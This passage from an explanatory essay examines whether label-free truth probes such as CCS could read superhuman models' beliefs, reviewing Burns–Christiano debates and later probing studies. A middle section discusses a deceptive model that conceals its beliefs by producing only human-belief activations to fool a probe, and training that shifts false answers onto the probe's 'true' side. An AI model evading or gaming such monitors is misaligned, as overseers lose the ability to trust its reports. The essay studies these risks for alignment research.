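Christiano was unsure whether that assumption would hold for superhuman knowledge. He accepted that a good predictor would in some sense represent the truth of claims that people can't judge, but it was much less clear to him why that representation would be very simple. Burns replied that he expected truth in future models to resemble sentiment in present ones, and asked what relevant difference there would be between the two.

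Burns agreed that many unsupervised methods, such as clustering, only work if truth has a simple representation. But he wanted to list enough properties of truth that nothing else would have them all, and he doubted that human judgement would help much with this. The rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true is only one such property. He added that CCS doesn't strictly need a linear direction, since the probe can be a small neural network. This had worked about as well in preliminary experiments, though less reliably.

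He also conceded that he was arguing less against Christiano's current thinking than against proposals that rely heavily on human feedback. One is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge. Another is amplification, in which a person answers hard questions by handing parts of them to AI assistants.

Christiano's objection is strongest if human opinion is harder to read from the activations than truth is, which may not be the case. Burns suspected that present models represent "truth of what a human would say" almost linearly, and he took Christiano to agree. If a larger model has one direction for its own belief and another for human opinion, a linear probe can read either, and we cannot tell them apart by preferring the simpler one. Labels that contain human mistakes would then push a supervised probe towards human opinion, so leaving them out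 has some value. Christiano expected stricter consistency checks to eliminate any rival feature that was simpler than a full simulation of human judgement. Using such checks is close to Burns's plan of combining several properties.

Another commenter preferred the word "contrastive" to "unsupervised", because finding contrast pairs in ordinary data would generally be as hard as labelling it. Yes-or-no questions supply these pairs automatically, but it is less clear how a researcher could use the method to get good answers to open-ended questions. Burns thought that true-or-false questions contain the main difficulty. With a working probe, developers could have a model write many open-ended answers and keep one that the probe rates as true, or train the model to write text that people find useful and the probe rates as true.

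### Labels as a check on the method

Christiano did see value in keeping labels out of training so that researchers could use them for validation. A probe that reaches high accuracy on labels it has never seen cannot have done so by copying them. Adding any available labels to training should only make a method more likely to work. But if a method performs well only with labels, he said, researchers should probably assume that it is overfitting, meaning that it has learned peculiarities of the labelled examples that will not hold elsewhere.

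Researchers could instead train a probe on labels and use consistency as the check, and Christiano was not sure which arrangement was better. Burns didn't think they would learn much from finding that a supervised probe was consistent in the ways they can test. This seems right for a single rule such as negation, because a probe trained on human opinion would be roughly consistent too. A larger set of logical rules would be a harder test.

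Validation is informative only if the result would have been unlikely otherwise, and Christiano and Burns disagreed about whether this was true of the 2022 accuracies. Christiano was not surprised that CCS could compete with zero-shot prompting, because he would expect the activations to contain a clean feature very similar to what the model is about to output. On this view, only the improvement over prompting counts as evidence. He estimated that this improvement closed about half of the gap between prompting and the supervised probe, and the averages for the five models give 40%. Burns agreed that the activations would contain such a feature, but he had expected to need labels to find it. Both accepted that the results give little evidence about whether future models will represent truth linearly.

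Recent work still uses labels in this supporting way. When Anthropic researchers tested label-free methods in 2026, they built contrast pairs much as Burns and colleagues had, and took activations from the layer where CCS performed best on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They presumably needed the known answers to find that layer. Someone studying questions too hard for humans to answer would have to choose the layer using ordinary questions and hope that it was also the right one for the harder questions.

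### Models that hide their beliefs, and training against the probe

The argument assumes that GPT-n does not try to hide what it believes. Burns explicitly assumed that the model is not "actively deceptive", meaning that it does not try to obscure its representations. This assumption excludes some of the cases in which people would most want to read a model's beliefs.

One commenter described how it could fail. A model that understood its own situation might perform at a superhuman level during training, and afterwards produce only the activations that go with what a human would believe, leaving a probe nothing else to find. The commenter called this close to a worst case, but thought that developers would need some check during training to prevent it. Burns expects that a lying model would leave some trace, for example by using different parts of the network when it lies. A model that still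 represents the truth while it deceives people may leave such a trace, but a sufficiently capable model might find a way to deceive itself first, as humans often do.

Concealment can also arise without any intention to deceive, if developers train a model by rewarding it whenever the probe rates its answer as true. Training can increase the reward by making more answers true, or by shifting the activations of false answers towards the "true" side of the probe. The reward is the same in both cases. Training never enforced the link between the probe's direction and the truth, so it can break that link.

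A commenter on the post objected to Burns's reliance on properties that networks merely happen to have. The commenter argued that a method that depends on them is probably not robust enough to optimize against, and considered such robustness an important requirement for any solution. They were mainly worried about training directly against the probe, and less about a model manipulating its own thoughts to fool it. They still thought a fragile probe could be useful for testing other techniques, as long as nobody optimized too hard against it.

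Burns accepted that his proposal would fail if developers trained a model against the probe. This did not worry him much, because he saw the problem without such training as a natural part of the full one that was easier to work on and contained much of the difficulty. Even a probe that developers never train against could give them something like a superhuman model that answers questions honestly, which they could use to build more robust methods. He had some ideas for extending the approach but did not describe them.

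However, it may be difficult to use a probe without optimizing against it, and both of the uses that Burns suggested for open-ended questions do this. Training a model to write text that the probe rates as true is what the objection warns against. Having the model write many answers and keeping the best-rated one is milder, since it doesn't change the model's weights, but it still selects for the probe's mistakes. If one answer in a thousand is false but gets a near-perfect rating, a single answer will almost never be one of these, but a batch of a thousand has a 63% chance of containing at least one, which may well be the one chosen.

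## Will larger models compute whether a statement is true?

A probe can find a model's assessment of whether a statement is true only if the model computes one. Burns expects much larger models to do this even for questions beyond human ability, and he gives two reasons.

Claim 1 is a thought experiment about very hard questions whose answers the model knows and people don't. Suppose somebody could list such questions with their correct answers, then prompt the model with the list followed by a new question of the same kind. Burns predicts that the model will answer the new question correctly, either by default or after small changes to its training. After a long run of correct answers, a good predictor of text should predict another correct answer.

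Claim 2 is that a model that can do this will learn to represent whether a text is true. Whoever wrote the answers in the prompt gets things right, and a model that recognizes this can better predict what they will write next. Burns compares truth to sentiment. Someone who has complained about a film for three sentences will probably complain in the fourth, so keeping track of how positive a text is helps a model predict it.

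Claim 1 seems likely, though nobody can test it without knowing the answers. Christiano accepted it. The proofs that OpenAI and Anthropic got from their models in late 2026 suggest that a model can give correct answers that no person had, although those models had probably had a lot of training beyond text prediction.

The argument is weakest where it moves from the prompt in the thought experiment to a statement on its own. The correct answers in that prompt make it useful for the model to check superhuman claims. A researcher using CCS doesn't have those answers and can only show the model a question with two candidate answers. In ordinary text, someone who makes a claim that nobody can check is guessing, and what comes next depends on what that person believes, not on whether the guess was right. A commenter under Burns's post therefore doubted that a model would be under much pressure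 to represent truth rather than agreement with the most accurate authors. A feature that represented such agreement could rate claims that no author has discussed, but it would repeat any mistake those authors share. Burns thought the commenter was probably right about many settings by default, but he expected truth to improve prediction in at least some others and suspected that this would be enough.

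Some text does depend on facts that its author doesn't control. A news report on a drug trial depends on how the trial went, so a model that predicts such reports well, like Burns's GPT-n, must predict the results. But a model can predict that a trial will fail without marking the sentence "This drug works" as false in an advertisement, because the advertisement continues the same way whether or not the drug works.

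### Why tracking truth can improve prediction

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reason for a model to track truth for ordinary facts. Its truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If a text has just called the moon landing a hoax, a model that registers that claim as false can assign a higher probability to the text later calling the Earth flat.

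They looked for such clustering in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled 71,274 events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of the events were false. If these were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be false 0.044% of the time, but the actual figure was about twice that, 0.09%. The share of false events also varied 23% more between articles than it would by chance. However, the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. The sentence "The rebels did not attack" contains an event labelled false, but the sentence may be true. The figures therefore show that events reported as not having happened cluster together, which is only indirect evidence about false statements.

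Ravfogel and colleagues studied the incentive in isolation by making up a language in which every text has four tokens, x y x′ y′. The tokens x and x′ are subjects, such as "the capital of France" and "Churchill's nationality", and y and y′ are attributes, such as "Paris" and "British". Each subject has one correct attribute. With probability ρ, both attributes in a text are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that has memorized the correct attributes can therefore use the first pair to predict whether the second will be correct.

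The benefit of doing so has a simple formula. A model that gives probability p to the token that comes next has a prediction error of −log₂ p bits. If it ignores the first pair, the best it can do for the last token is to give the correct attribute a probability of about ρ and spread the remaining 1 − ρ evenly over all attributes. Compare this with a model that knows which kind of text it is reading:

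- In a true text, the informed model has no error, while the other has an error of −log₂ ρ.
- In a random text, neither can tell which of the many attributes will come up, but the uninformed model has an extra error of −log₂(1 − ρ) because it reserved most of its probability for the correct one.

Weighting the two savings by how often each kind of text occurs gives the average gain when there are very many attributes:

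H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

The gain peaks at 1 bit when ρ = 0.5. At ρ = 0.99 it is only about 0.08 bits, because the model saves 6.6 bits on a random text but only one text in a hundred is random. Tracking truth therefore helps little when almost all the texts are accurate. Even so, Ravfogel and colleagues found that their models learned to separate true from false at ρ = 0.999, where the gain is about 0.01 bits, although it took them longer.

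### How a small network separates true from false

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with a single layer. They could work out what it had learned. When the network reads a subject, it adds a vector for the memorized attribute and subtracts one for the subject itself. When it reads an attribute, it does the reverse, adding a vector for the subject that the attribute belongs to and subtracting one for the attribute. After "the capital of France, Paris", these contributions largely cancel out. After "the capital of France, Rome", what remains is

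[capital of Italy] − [capital of France] + [Paris] − [Rome]

so the activations for a false statement form a longer vector than those for a true one.

A linear probe can't use this difference directly, because the remainder points in a different direction for each false statement. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no linear probe can separate all the true pairs from the false ones at this stage. The pairs become separable after layer normalization, a standard step that rescales each vector to the same length. Suppose every vector contains an entry of 1 that marks its position in the text, and the vector's length is 1.4 for a true pair and 2 for a false pair. Dividing each vector by its length changes the entry to about 0.7 for the true pair and 0.5 for the false one. A probe with a threshold of 0.6 on this entry classifies both correctly.

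The same rescaling changes the network's prediction. After a true pair, the rescaling increases the score of the attribute the network memorized for the second subject, and the network predicts that attribute confidently. After a false pair, the correct attributes of the first and second subjects get equal scores, so the prediction is much less certain.

In a version with 512 subjects and 512 attributes, where the network also learned its token vectors and attention pattern, training had two phases. Within 1,000 batches, the network had memorized the facts and gave the correct attribute a probability close to 1, even after a false pair. The linear separation appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the network began to lower the probability of the correct attribute after a false pair.

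At ρ = 1, where every text is true, this version never developed the separation. Checking the first pair doesn't improve its predictions in that case, and an analysis of a simplified case suggests that training shifts its attention to the second subject alone. When attention was fixed so that the network had to use the first pair, the separation appeared even at ρ = 1. Whether a model computes the truth of a statement can therefore depend on whether the rest of the network uses the earlier text.

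### Tests on language models

Ravfogel and colleagues next trained small transformers on English sentences. They took facts from CounterFact, a collection of simple assertions about things like where people work or what languages they speak, and made false versions by swapping in another answer of the same type. They joined sentences into pairs that were both true or both false. Networks with two, five and nine layers again memorized the facts first and separated true from false later. In the example reported in detail, the final layer separated the two almost perfectly. Each network learned only one type of fact, so the experiment could not show whether one truth direction covers several types.

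These networks learned from text that the researchers had arranged to fit the hypothesis, whereas Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, learned from natural text. Llama gave the correct last word of a third sentence a probability about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences about people's languages than after two true ones. This is much like Claim 1 for ordinary facts, since correct statements in the prompt make a correct continuation more likely.

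A linear probe could also tell true sentences from false ones in Llama's middle and later layers with over 95% accuracy. To test whether the model uses this information, Ravfogel and colleagues subtracted the average activations of false sentences from those of true ones, multiplied the difference by three, and added it at layer 11. This tended to raise the probability of the correct word, even after false sentences. Because adding this difference affects what the model predicts, the result is stronger evidence that the model uses the information than the probe's accuracy alone.

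They also tested copies of EleutherAI's Pythia-6.9B saved at different points in training. Each prompt ended with a factual statement, and the statements before it were either all true or all false. The table gives the share of final statements that the model completed correctly, how much more uncertain its predictions were after false statements than after true ones, and how well a linear probe could tell the two kinds of context apart. The probe's score is an AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

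| Training step | Correct completions | Extra uncertainty after false statements | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.219 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.286 | 0.67 |
| 40,000 | 72.7% | 0.329 | 0.76 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.419 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.83 |

The two phases overlap here. The probe improves while the model is still memorizing, which Ravfogel and colleagues attribute to the steady supply of new facts during training. In Pythia, the separation builds up gradually over many layers, and they found no sign that layer normalization creates it. Large models may therefore use a different mechanism from the small network's, which Ravfogel and colleagues present as only one possibility. The results from Llama and Pythia are consistent with the incentive behind that mechanism. But they cover only one size of each model, so they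 don't show whether larger models track truth better.

### The frequent answer and the true answer

In all of these experiments, "truth" has a narrow meaning. Ravfogel and colleagues define the true attribute of a subject in their artificial language as the attribute that appears with it most often in the training data. The network has no other access to the facts. If most texts state that a goldfish forgets within seconds, such a network would treat the myth as true and the correction as false. The false sentences from CounterFact don't test this, because they contain swapped answers that few people believe.

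The mechanism also needs a memorized answer to compare with the statement. For a question beyond human ability, no answer appears often in the training text, so a model would have to work one out and then compare it with the statement. A larger model might learn to do both, but these experiments only involve facts that the training text repeats.

A model also has less incentive to compute whether a statement is true when the question is superhuman. In the artificial language, the first pair helps predict the second because a text that gets one fact right also gets the next one right. If the first pair concerns a question that nobody can answer, careful and careless writers can both only guess. A correct guess is then no evidence of a careful writer, so it doesn't help predict the second pair. A model could still use statements that people can check to recognize a careful writer and then predict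 what that writer will guess, but that gives it no reason to evaluate whether the guess is true.

This could change as AI systems write more of the text that later models learn from. A document with one correct proof no human had found, such as some of the preprints OpenAI released in October 2026, may well contain others. If enough training text were like this, knowing whether superhuman statements are true would help a model predict the text, much as Claim 2 requires.

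### Knowledge that is not connected to language

A system can also know a great deal without representing whether any sentence is true, as in Burns's example of MuZero. Of Burns's three worries about GPT-n, this one concerned Christiano most, and it led him to ask for tests on networks that play Go.

The closest published work concerns chess. AlphaZero, another DeepMind system, learned the game by playing against itself, without using human games. It combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched the network's activations for concepts that human players might not have.

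Their method also works by contrast. For a given position, they took the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred and other sequences that its search had considered and rated lower. If z⁺ₜ stands for the activations at step t of the preferred sequence and z⁻ₜ for those of a worse one, they looked for a direction v that solves

minimize ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and minimizing it keeps most of them at zero. The result is a feature that is at least as strong in the preferred line of play as in the alternatives. For plans that avoid something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed. No person has to name the concept or label any positions. But the method relies on AlphaZero's own judgement of which line is better, whereas CCS avoids relying on a model's output. That is reasonable in chess,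 where the results of games show how good the system's judgement is.

Schut and colleagues then discarded the 97.6% of candidate concepts that they could not teach to an earlier version of the network that didn't know them. They also removed 27.1% of the rest because activations from AlphaZero's games did not describe them consistently better than activations from human games. There was some reason to expect new concepts. In one late layer, activations from 17,184 positions in AlphaZero's games varied along 8,269 dimensions, compared with 7,857 for the same number of positions from human games, even though the human positions themselves were very slightly more varied.

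Four chess grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each player attempted only 12 or 16 puzzles at each stage, so the fourth player's improvement was a single puzzle. Together, the four went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All of them saw AlphaZero's solutions, so we can't tell from the scores whether they improved by learning a particular concept, by practicing, or by getting used to AlphaZero's style. Even so, the study is some evidence that people can use linear directions, without human labels, to extract knowledge they lacked from a superhuman system.

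It doesn't answer Christiano's question, though, because none of these concepts is a judgement about a sentence. In one position, most players would capture a pawn with a rook, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. The method yields only a direction in the activations and a set of positions that exemplify it, so the grandmasters had to work out the idea for themselves. CCS couldn't be applied here, since AlphaZero can't process "White should regroup on the queenside" as true or false. If a larger language model had knowledge of this kind, a truth probe could miss it even though other methods could find it.

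A language model is a less extreme case than AlphaZero, because the text it learned from consists of sentences. But it can still use information without putting it into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied this in Anthropic's Claude models. For every token in the vocabulary, they estimated how a small change in the activations would affect the model's tendency to produce that token now or later, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts. This gives a direction for each token, and the most active directions at a given moment indicate which words the model is disposed to produce.

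In one experiment, a model read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When it was asked for the next word, it gave a suitable adjective, but "adjective" wasn't among its most active words as it read the passage. When it was asked which part of speech would come next, "adjective" was among its most active words at three points in the same passage. The result was similar for the past tense. The model thus used a property in both cases, but represented the property's name only when the question required it.

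This bears on Burns's worry only to a limited extent. It shows that a model can use information without being able to report it, and the same might be true of its knowledge of the world. But a probe doesn't need the model to be able to report the information. The part of speech was somewhere in the activations under both questions, and a supervised probe might have found it. CCS also needs the model to compare the information behind a statement with the statement itself, and examples about grammar can't show whether a model does this for a claim about the world.

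### Prompting or training a model to consider truth

Burns suggested that if GPT-n doesn't by default represent whether superhuman statements are true, developers could write a prompt that leads the model to assign some probability to the text having a truthful, superhuman author. To predict what such an author would write, the model would have to compute what is true. Developers could also change how the model is trained. Burns thought that getting the model to compute whether a statement is true should be easier than getting it to report the truth, because a probe can extract the answer.

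Almost all of the many superhuman authors in human text are fictional, so a model given a prompt of this kind may predict what people imagine a superhuman author would write, which could be quite different from the truth. The correct answers in Claim 1 would rule this out, but nobody has correct answers to superhuman questions.

There is better evidence for the general idea that instructions can change what a model computes. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about an old painting while working out 3² − 2. Partway through the copying, "nine" appeared among the active words in its middle layers and "seven" in later ones, although the model wrote only the sentence about the painting. The target words almost never appeared without such an instruction, but they appeared in a substantial fraction of trials with one, and more often in larger models. An instruction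 to consider whether each statement is true might work the same way. But the model could already give the answer to this arithmetic if asked, so the experiment doesn't show that a prompt could connect language to knowledge that wasn't already connected to it.

Training can also change what a model represents when nobody asks it anything. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, and representations of words such as "honest" and "integrity" became active in its layers. Removing those representations largely undid the improvement. Developers could similarly train a model to state whether a claim is true when interrupted, in the hope that it would then evaluate claims without being asked.

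Larger models may well compute whether ordinary claims are true. On questions people can't answer, however, developers could not tell which of the model's statements to reward. They would have to train on questions people can answer, which might produce something like the human simulator in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which answers as a human would.

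## Will truth be stored in a form that a simple probe can read?

A larger model may compute whether a statement is true but store the result in a form that no simple probe can read. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations, so it works only if true and false statements lie towards opposite ends of some direction. Burns expected this to hold even in a model that knows more than people do.

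### The linear representation hypothesis

His expectation follows from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent meaningful properties of their input as directions in activation space. If this holds for truth, a linear probe could find the direction that represents it.

Burns drew his evidence for linear representations from three kinds of network. Older systems assigned each word a list of numbers, called a word vector. Male words differ from their female counterparts by about the same list of numbers in every pair, so that difference is a direction, and it leads from "king" to "queen". There is evidence that language models also represent the sentiment of a text linearly, although sentiment is more abstract. When researchers train a network on photographs without labels, a linear probe on its activations can then learn to name the objects with high accuracy.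 Burns thought the pattern was general enough to bet that it would "more or less hold" for the first superhuman models. The reviewer who returned to his post in 2024 added that small transformers trained on Othello and chess represent the state of the game linearly.

Another reason to expect truth to be stored along a direction is that each layer works largely by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so it can pick up a property stored this way in one step. But this form isn't guaranteed. In the one-layer network that Ravfogel and colleagues analysed, no linear probe could separate all the true pairs from the false ones until a rescaling step changed the activations.

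These examples all involve properties that people can label, such as the sentiment of a review or the position of a chess piece. They make it plausible that a model will store the truth of ordinary claims as a direction, but they are weaker evidence about claims that nobody can check. Christiano pointed out that the 2022 experiments did not test the hypothesis either, because CCS and the supervised probe were both linear. The supervised probe got about 16% of the questions wrong, and the experiments don't show whether the models didn't know those answers or stored them in another form.

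### Simpler than the alternatives

Christiano's hypothesis only requires reporting the truth to be simpler than using the model's knowledge to give whichever answer scores best in training, even if truth isn't simple in absolute terms.

To find the best-scoring answer, the human simulator has to work out what a person would conclude. A linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B has only 4,096 weights and a threshold, far too little to do this. Researchers who search only among linear probes can therefore find only quantities that the model has already computed and stored along some direction. If the linear representation hypothesis is right, truth is one of them. Popular opinion may be another, in which case preferring simple probes won't distinguish it from truth.

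A linear probe can also fit labels that follow no real pattern. With 4,096 numbers for each statement, it can perfectly match almost any labelling of 4,000 statements, so only its performance on new statements counts. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how much of that performance depends on the model's training. They gave Llama 3.1 8B random weights and trained four kinds of probe on its activations for statements about animals. On new statements, the probes had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.58. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With the model's real weights, all four probes scored 1.0, so the direction they found must come from the model's training.

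### Three ways to improve with scale

The claim that truth directions improve in larger models can mean three different things:

- **Higher accuracy.** A probe gets more statements right of the kind it was trained on. A larger model that knows more capital cities will produce this improvement even if it stores truth exactly as a smaller one does.
- **Wider generalization.** The same direction also works on other topics, phrasings and tasks.
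- **Simpler form.** A simple probe comes closer to what a more flexible one, or one with more help from labels, can achieve.

Burns's argument depends mostly on whether models store truth in a form that a simple probe can read, and whether the probe generalizes from ordinary questions to superhuman ones. A label-free probe can be trained directly on superhuman questions, so it may not strictly need a direction that carries over from ordinary ones. But researchers can measure the probe's accuracy only on ordinary questions, and this tells them little about its accuracy on superhuman ones unless the same direction works for both.

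### The test of negation

In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that truth directions carry over between topics and sentence structures. Other researchers then found that probes trained on plain statements can fail when "not" is added to those statements. This failure matters because someone who knows that Paris is in France also knows that "Paris is not in France" is false.

Bao and colleagues suspected that the problem was in the models. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics, including cities, inventors and chemical symbols, and tested them on the negated versions. They counted a topic as a success if the AUC was above 0.5.

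| Model | Topics on which probes generalized |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and instruction-tuned | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 6 of 6 |

This is evidence of wider generalization, but the threshold is very low. A probe with no information about truth would pass about three of the six topics by luck, so passing four means little. If the topics were independent, it would have a 1 in 64 chance of passing all six. Passing none, as happened with the smallest model, is equally unlikely, which suggests that its probes had picked up a direction that reverses under negation. The models also differ in more than size. Llama 3.1 8B did as well as the larger but older Llama 2 13B, so Bao and colleagues attribute the trend to general capability.

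The reversal has a geometric explanation, which Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed in 2024. Let t_A be the average activations of true affirmative statements minus those of false ones, and t_N the same difference for negated statements. Each can be built from two parts:

t_G = ½(t_A + t_N), t_P = ½(t_A − t_N)

so that t_A = t_G + t_P and t_N = t_G − t_P. The general part, t_G, points towards truth in both kinds of statement. The polarity part, t_P, points towards truth in affirmative statements and towards falsehood in negated ones. If a probe uses t_A as its direction, the average separation it gives between true and false negated statements is

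t_A · t_N = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

The probe works on negated statements if the general part is longer than the polarity part, does no better than guessing if the two are equally long, and gets the answers backwards if the general part is shorter.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reports a test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. A direction found on affirmative statements had an AUC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction reached 0.954 on the negated statements, so the model did contain information about whether they were true.

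This is a particular problem for label-free methods. Vicidomini also took pairs of statements that differed only in truth, some pairs affirmative and others negated, and looked for the most prominent direction among the differences between their activations. That direction was almost identical to the polarity part (cosine similarity 0.959) and had little in common with the general part (0.157). A researcher who used it would get the affirmative statements right and the negated ones backwards, or the reverse, and to correct this would need to know that negation was the problem.

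### Layers

Choosing the right layer may remove much of the trouble that probes have with negation. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on new statements of the same form. But between layers 4 and 10, these probes had an AUC close to 0 on statements like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked on both kinds of statement.

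The two parts of the truth difference change along with this. At layer 7, the polarity part accounts for about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general part for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounts for about a third, and in later layers the general part accounts for more. Bürger and colleagues had analysed layer 12, so Poulis and colleagues regard the two-dimensional structure found there as a stage in the model's processing rather than its final representation of truth.

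This complicates the comparison between model sizes. Bao and colleagues took activations for Llama 3.1 8B from layers 12 and 13, close to where the two parts are equal and a probe should have mixed success with negation. Using too early a layer may therefore partly explain why the model passed only four of six tests. Llama 3.1 70B may generalize better because it is larger, or because the layer chosen for it happened to be further along in this process.

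Someone studying superhuman questions would also have to choose which layer to probe, and the best layer depends on the task. Poulis and colleagues found that the truth of simple facts became readable in early to middle layers, while the truth of arithmetic statements became readable in much later layers.

### Harder tasks and different instructions

Poulis and colleagues tested arithmetic and counting, where a model can't simply recall the answer. They wrote equations with one, two or three operations, half of them wrong, and statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. At layer 25, true and false equations were clearly separate when they had one operation, but increasingly mixed when they had two or three. A probe trained on two-operation equations had an AUC below 0.65 on three-operation ones.

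A poor score can mean either that the model stores truth in a complicated form or that it hasn't computed the answer. The second is quite possible for an equation like (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13, since the model has to finish the calculation by the time it reaches the full stop. Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the models could solve these problems when asked, so the equations alone aren't evidence against the linear hypothesis.

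The counting task is better evidence against a single direction. A probe trained on lists of five cities reached 0.82 on such lists, so the activations contained a good deal of information about the answer. A probe trained on lists of two cities reached only 0.57 on the same five-city statements. Apparently, the model can judge two cities by comparing two facts but has to keep a count for five, and it represents the results along different directions. Longer lists also make longer sentences, which may explain some of the drop. All four models in the study were small, with 2 to 9 billion weights.

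Instructions also change the direction. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and trained new probes. For simple facts, the new directions were nearly at right angles to the old ones, and the old probes failed at some layers when given activations from the new prompt. But different wordings of the instruction led to similar directions, and the instruction made the probes generalize better. A probe trained on two-operation equations transferred only weakly to simple facts without the instruction, but with it the average AUC was 0.96.

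This gives some support to Burns's suggestion that developers could prompt a model to consider whether a text is true. It also means a probe has to be used with the type of prompt it was trained on. This is easy to arrange for a label-free method, because the researcher writes all the prompts.

### Statements in unfamiliar wording

Questions that humans can't answer may look quite unlike anything in a model's training text. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of unfamiliar wording by adding typos and stray punctuation to statements, rearranging them into Yoda's word order, and translating them into French and Spanish. They measured unfamiliarity by perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability.

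New probes were trained on the altered statements, so a lower AUC means that true and false statements had become harder to tell apart in the activations, not just that the direction separating them had moved. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, linear probes had an AUC of at least 0.96 on simple statements, but it fell steadily as perplexity rose. Translation lowered AUC more than its perplexity would predict. Negation did not lower it, at least for a nonlinear probe, which suggests that earlier failures on negated statements came from probes picking the wrong direction, not from missing information.

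Larger models did not do better. Of the ten models, the largest, Llama 3.1 70B, lost separation fastest, with a slope of −1.53 for the nonlinear probe. The much smaller Gemma 3 4B lost it slowest, with a slope of −0.07. When Haller and colleagues instead asked the Llama models directly whether each statement was true, the larger ones were slightly more robust. On this measure, scale improved the models' output but not the activations a probe reads, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to replace prompting with a probe.

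Overfitting may be a less worrying explanation. A probe on the 70B model receives 8,192 numbers per statement, twice as many as on the 8B model, so it may overfit more when the number of statements stays the same. The edits were also artificial, and Haller and colleagues didn't test natural paraphrases because they are hard to generate reliably. Unfamiliar subject matter wasn't always a problem either. Electrical engineering questions had high perplexity before the edits but withstood them well, while American history questions had low perplexity and did badly.

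*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tests whether a direction found on the original wording of TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, still works on paraphrases in models fine-tuned on wrong answers. The AUC was at least 0.9997 on the original wording. On paraphrases of 106 held-out questions, it fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, whether the paraphrases replaced single words, changed the sentence structure, or came from translating the questions into another language and back. The model with 9 billion weights did no better than the one with 1.4 billion.

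These two experiments found different problems. If true and false statements lie close together in the activations, as with Haller and colleagues' edits, no linear probe will do well. If the direction fails only on new wording, a better one may exist, and training on several phrasings might find it. The almost perfect score on the original wording suggests the probe had learned something specific to those sentences. Fine-tuning on wrong answers may also have created a more superficial feature than ordinary training would.

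### Directions that reverse during a conversation

A model may also change which statements lie on the "true" side as a conversation goes on. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B with basic questions such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. To make the probe more robust, they included versions of the questions from a conversation in which the user declares "opposite day" and the model gives wrong answers.

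The model then processed conversations that other models had produced. In one, an AI discusses its own consciousness. In another, an AI describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The probe still separated right from wrong answers to the basic questions, but for questions about the topic of the conversation, it scored the wrong answers as more factual than the right ones. The model's own answers changed too. Its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% with no conversation to 0% after the chakra conversation.

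The direction seems to follow the role the model is playing. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they are conscious, the scores moved back and forth with each speaker. The scores hardly changed after a science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun, which the model had no reason to treat as its own view. Lampinen and colleagues think role-play explains these results better than a change in the model's knowledge does.

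The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 and almost absent in the 4-billion-weight version. Larger models may therefore have less stable truth directions, although Lampinen and colleagues could not tell whether the difference was due to size itself or to how poorly the smallest model handled long conversations. They tested only a few conversations, and some of the questions about consciousness have no settled answer.

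CCS did worse than the supervised probe. Lampinen and colleagues ran it 100 times and kept the 70 runs that got at least 90% of held-out basic questions right without a preceding conversation. After a long conversation, many of these did worse than chance even on basic questions. This is a serious problem for monitoring chatbots, because a fixed probe could classify a chatbot's answers as true just when it starts to assert falsehoods. It matters less for questions beyond human ability, which a researcher can ask one at a time in a fresh context.

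### One general direction or many

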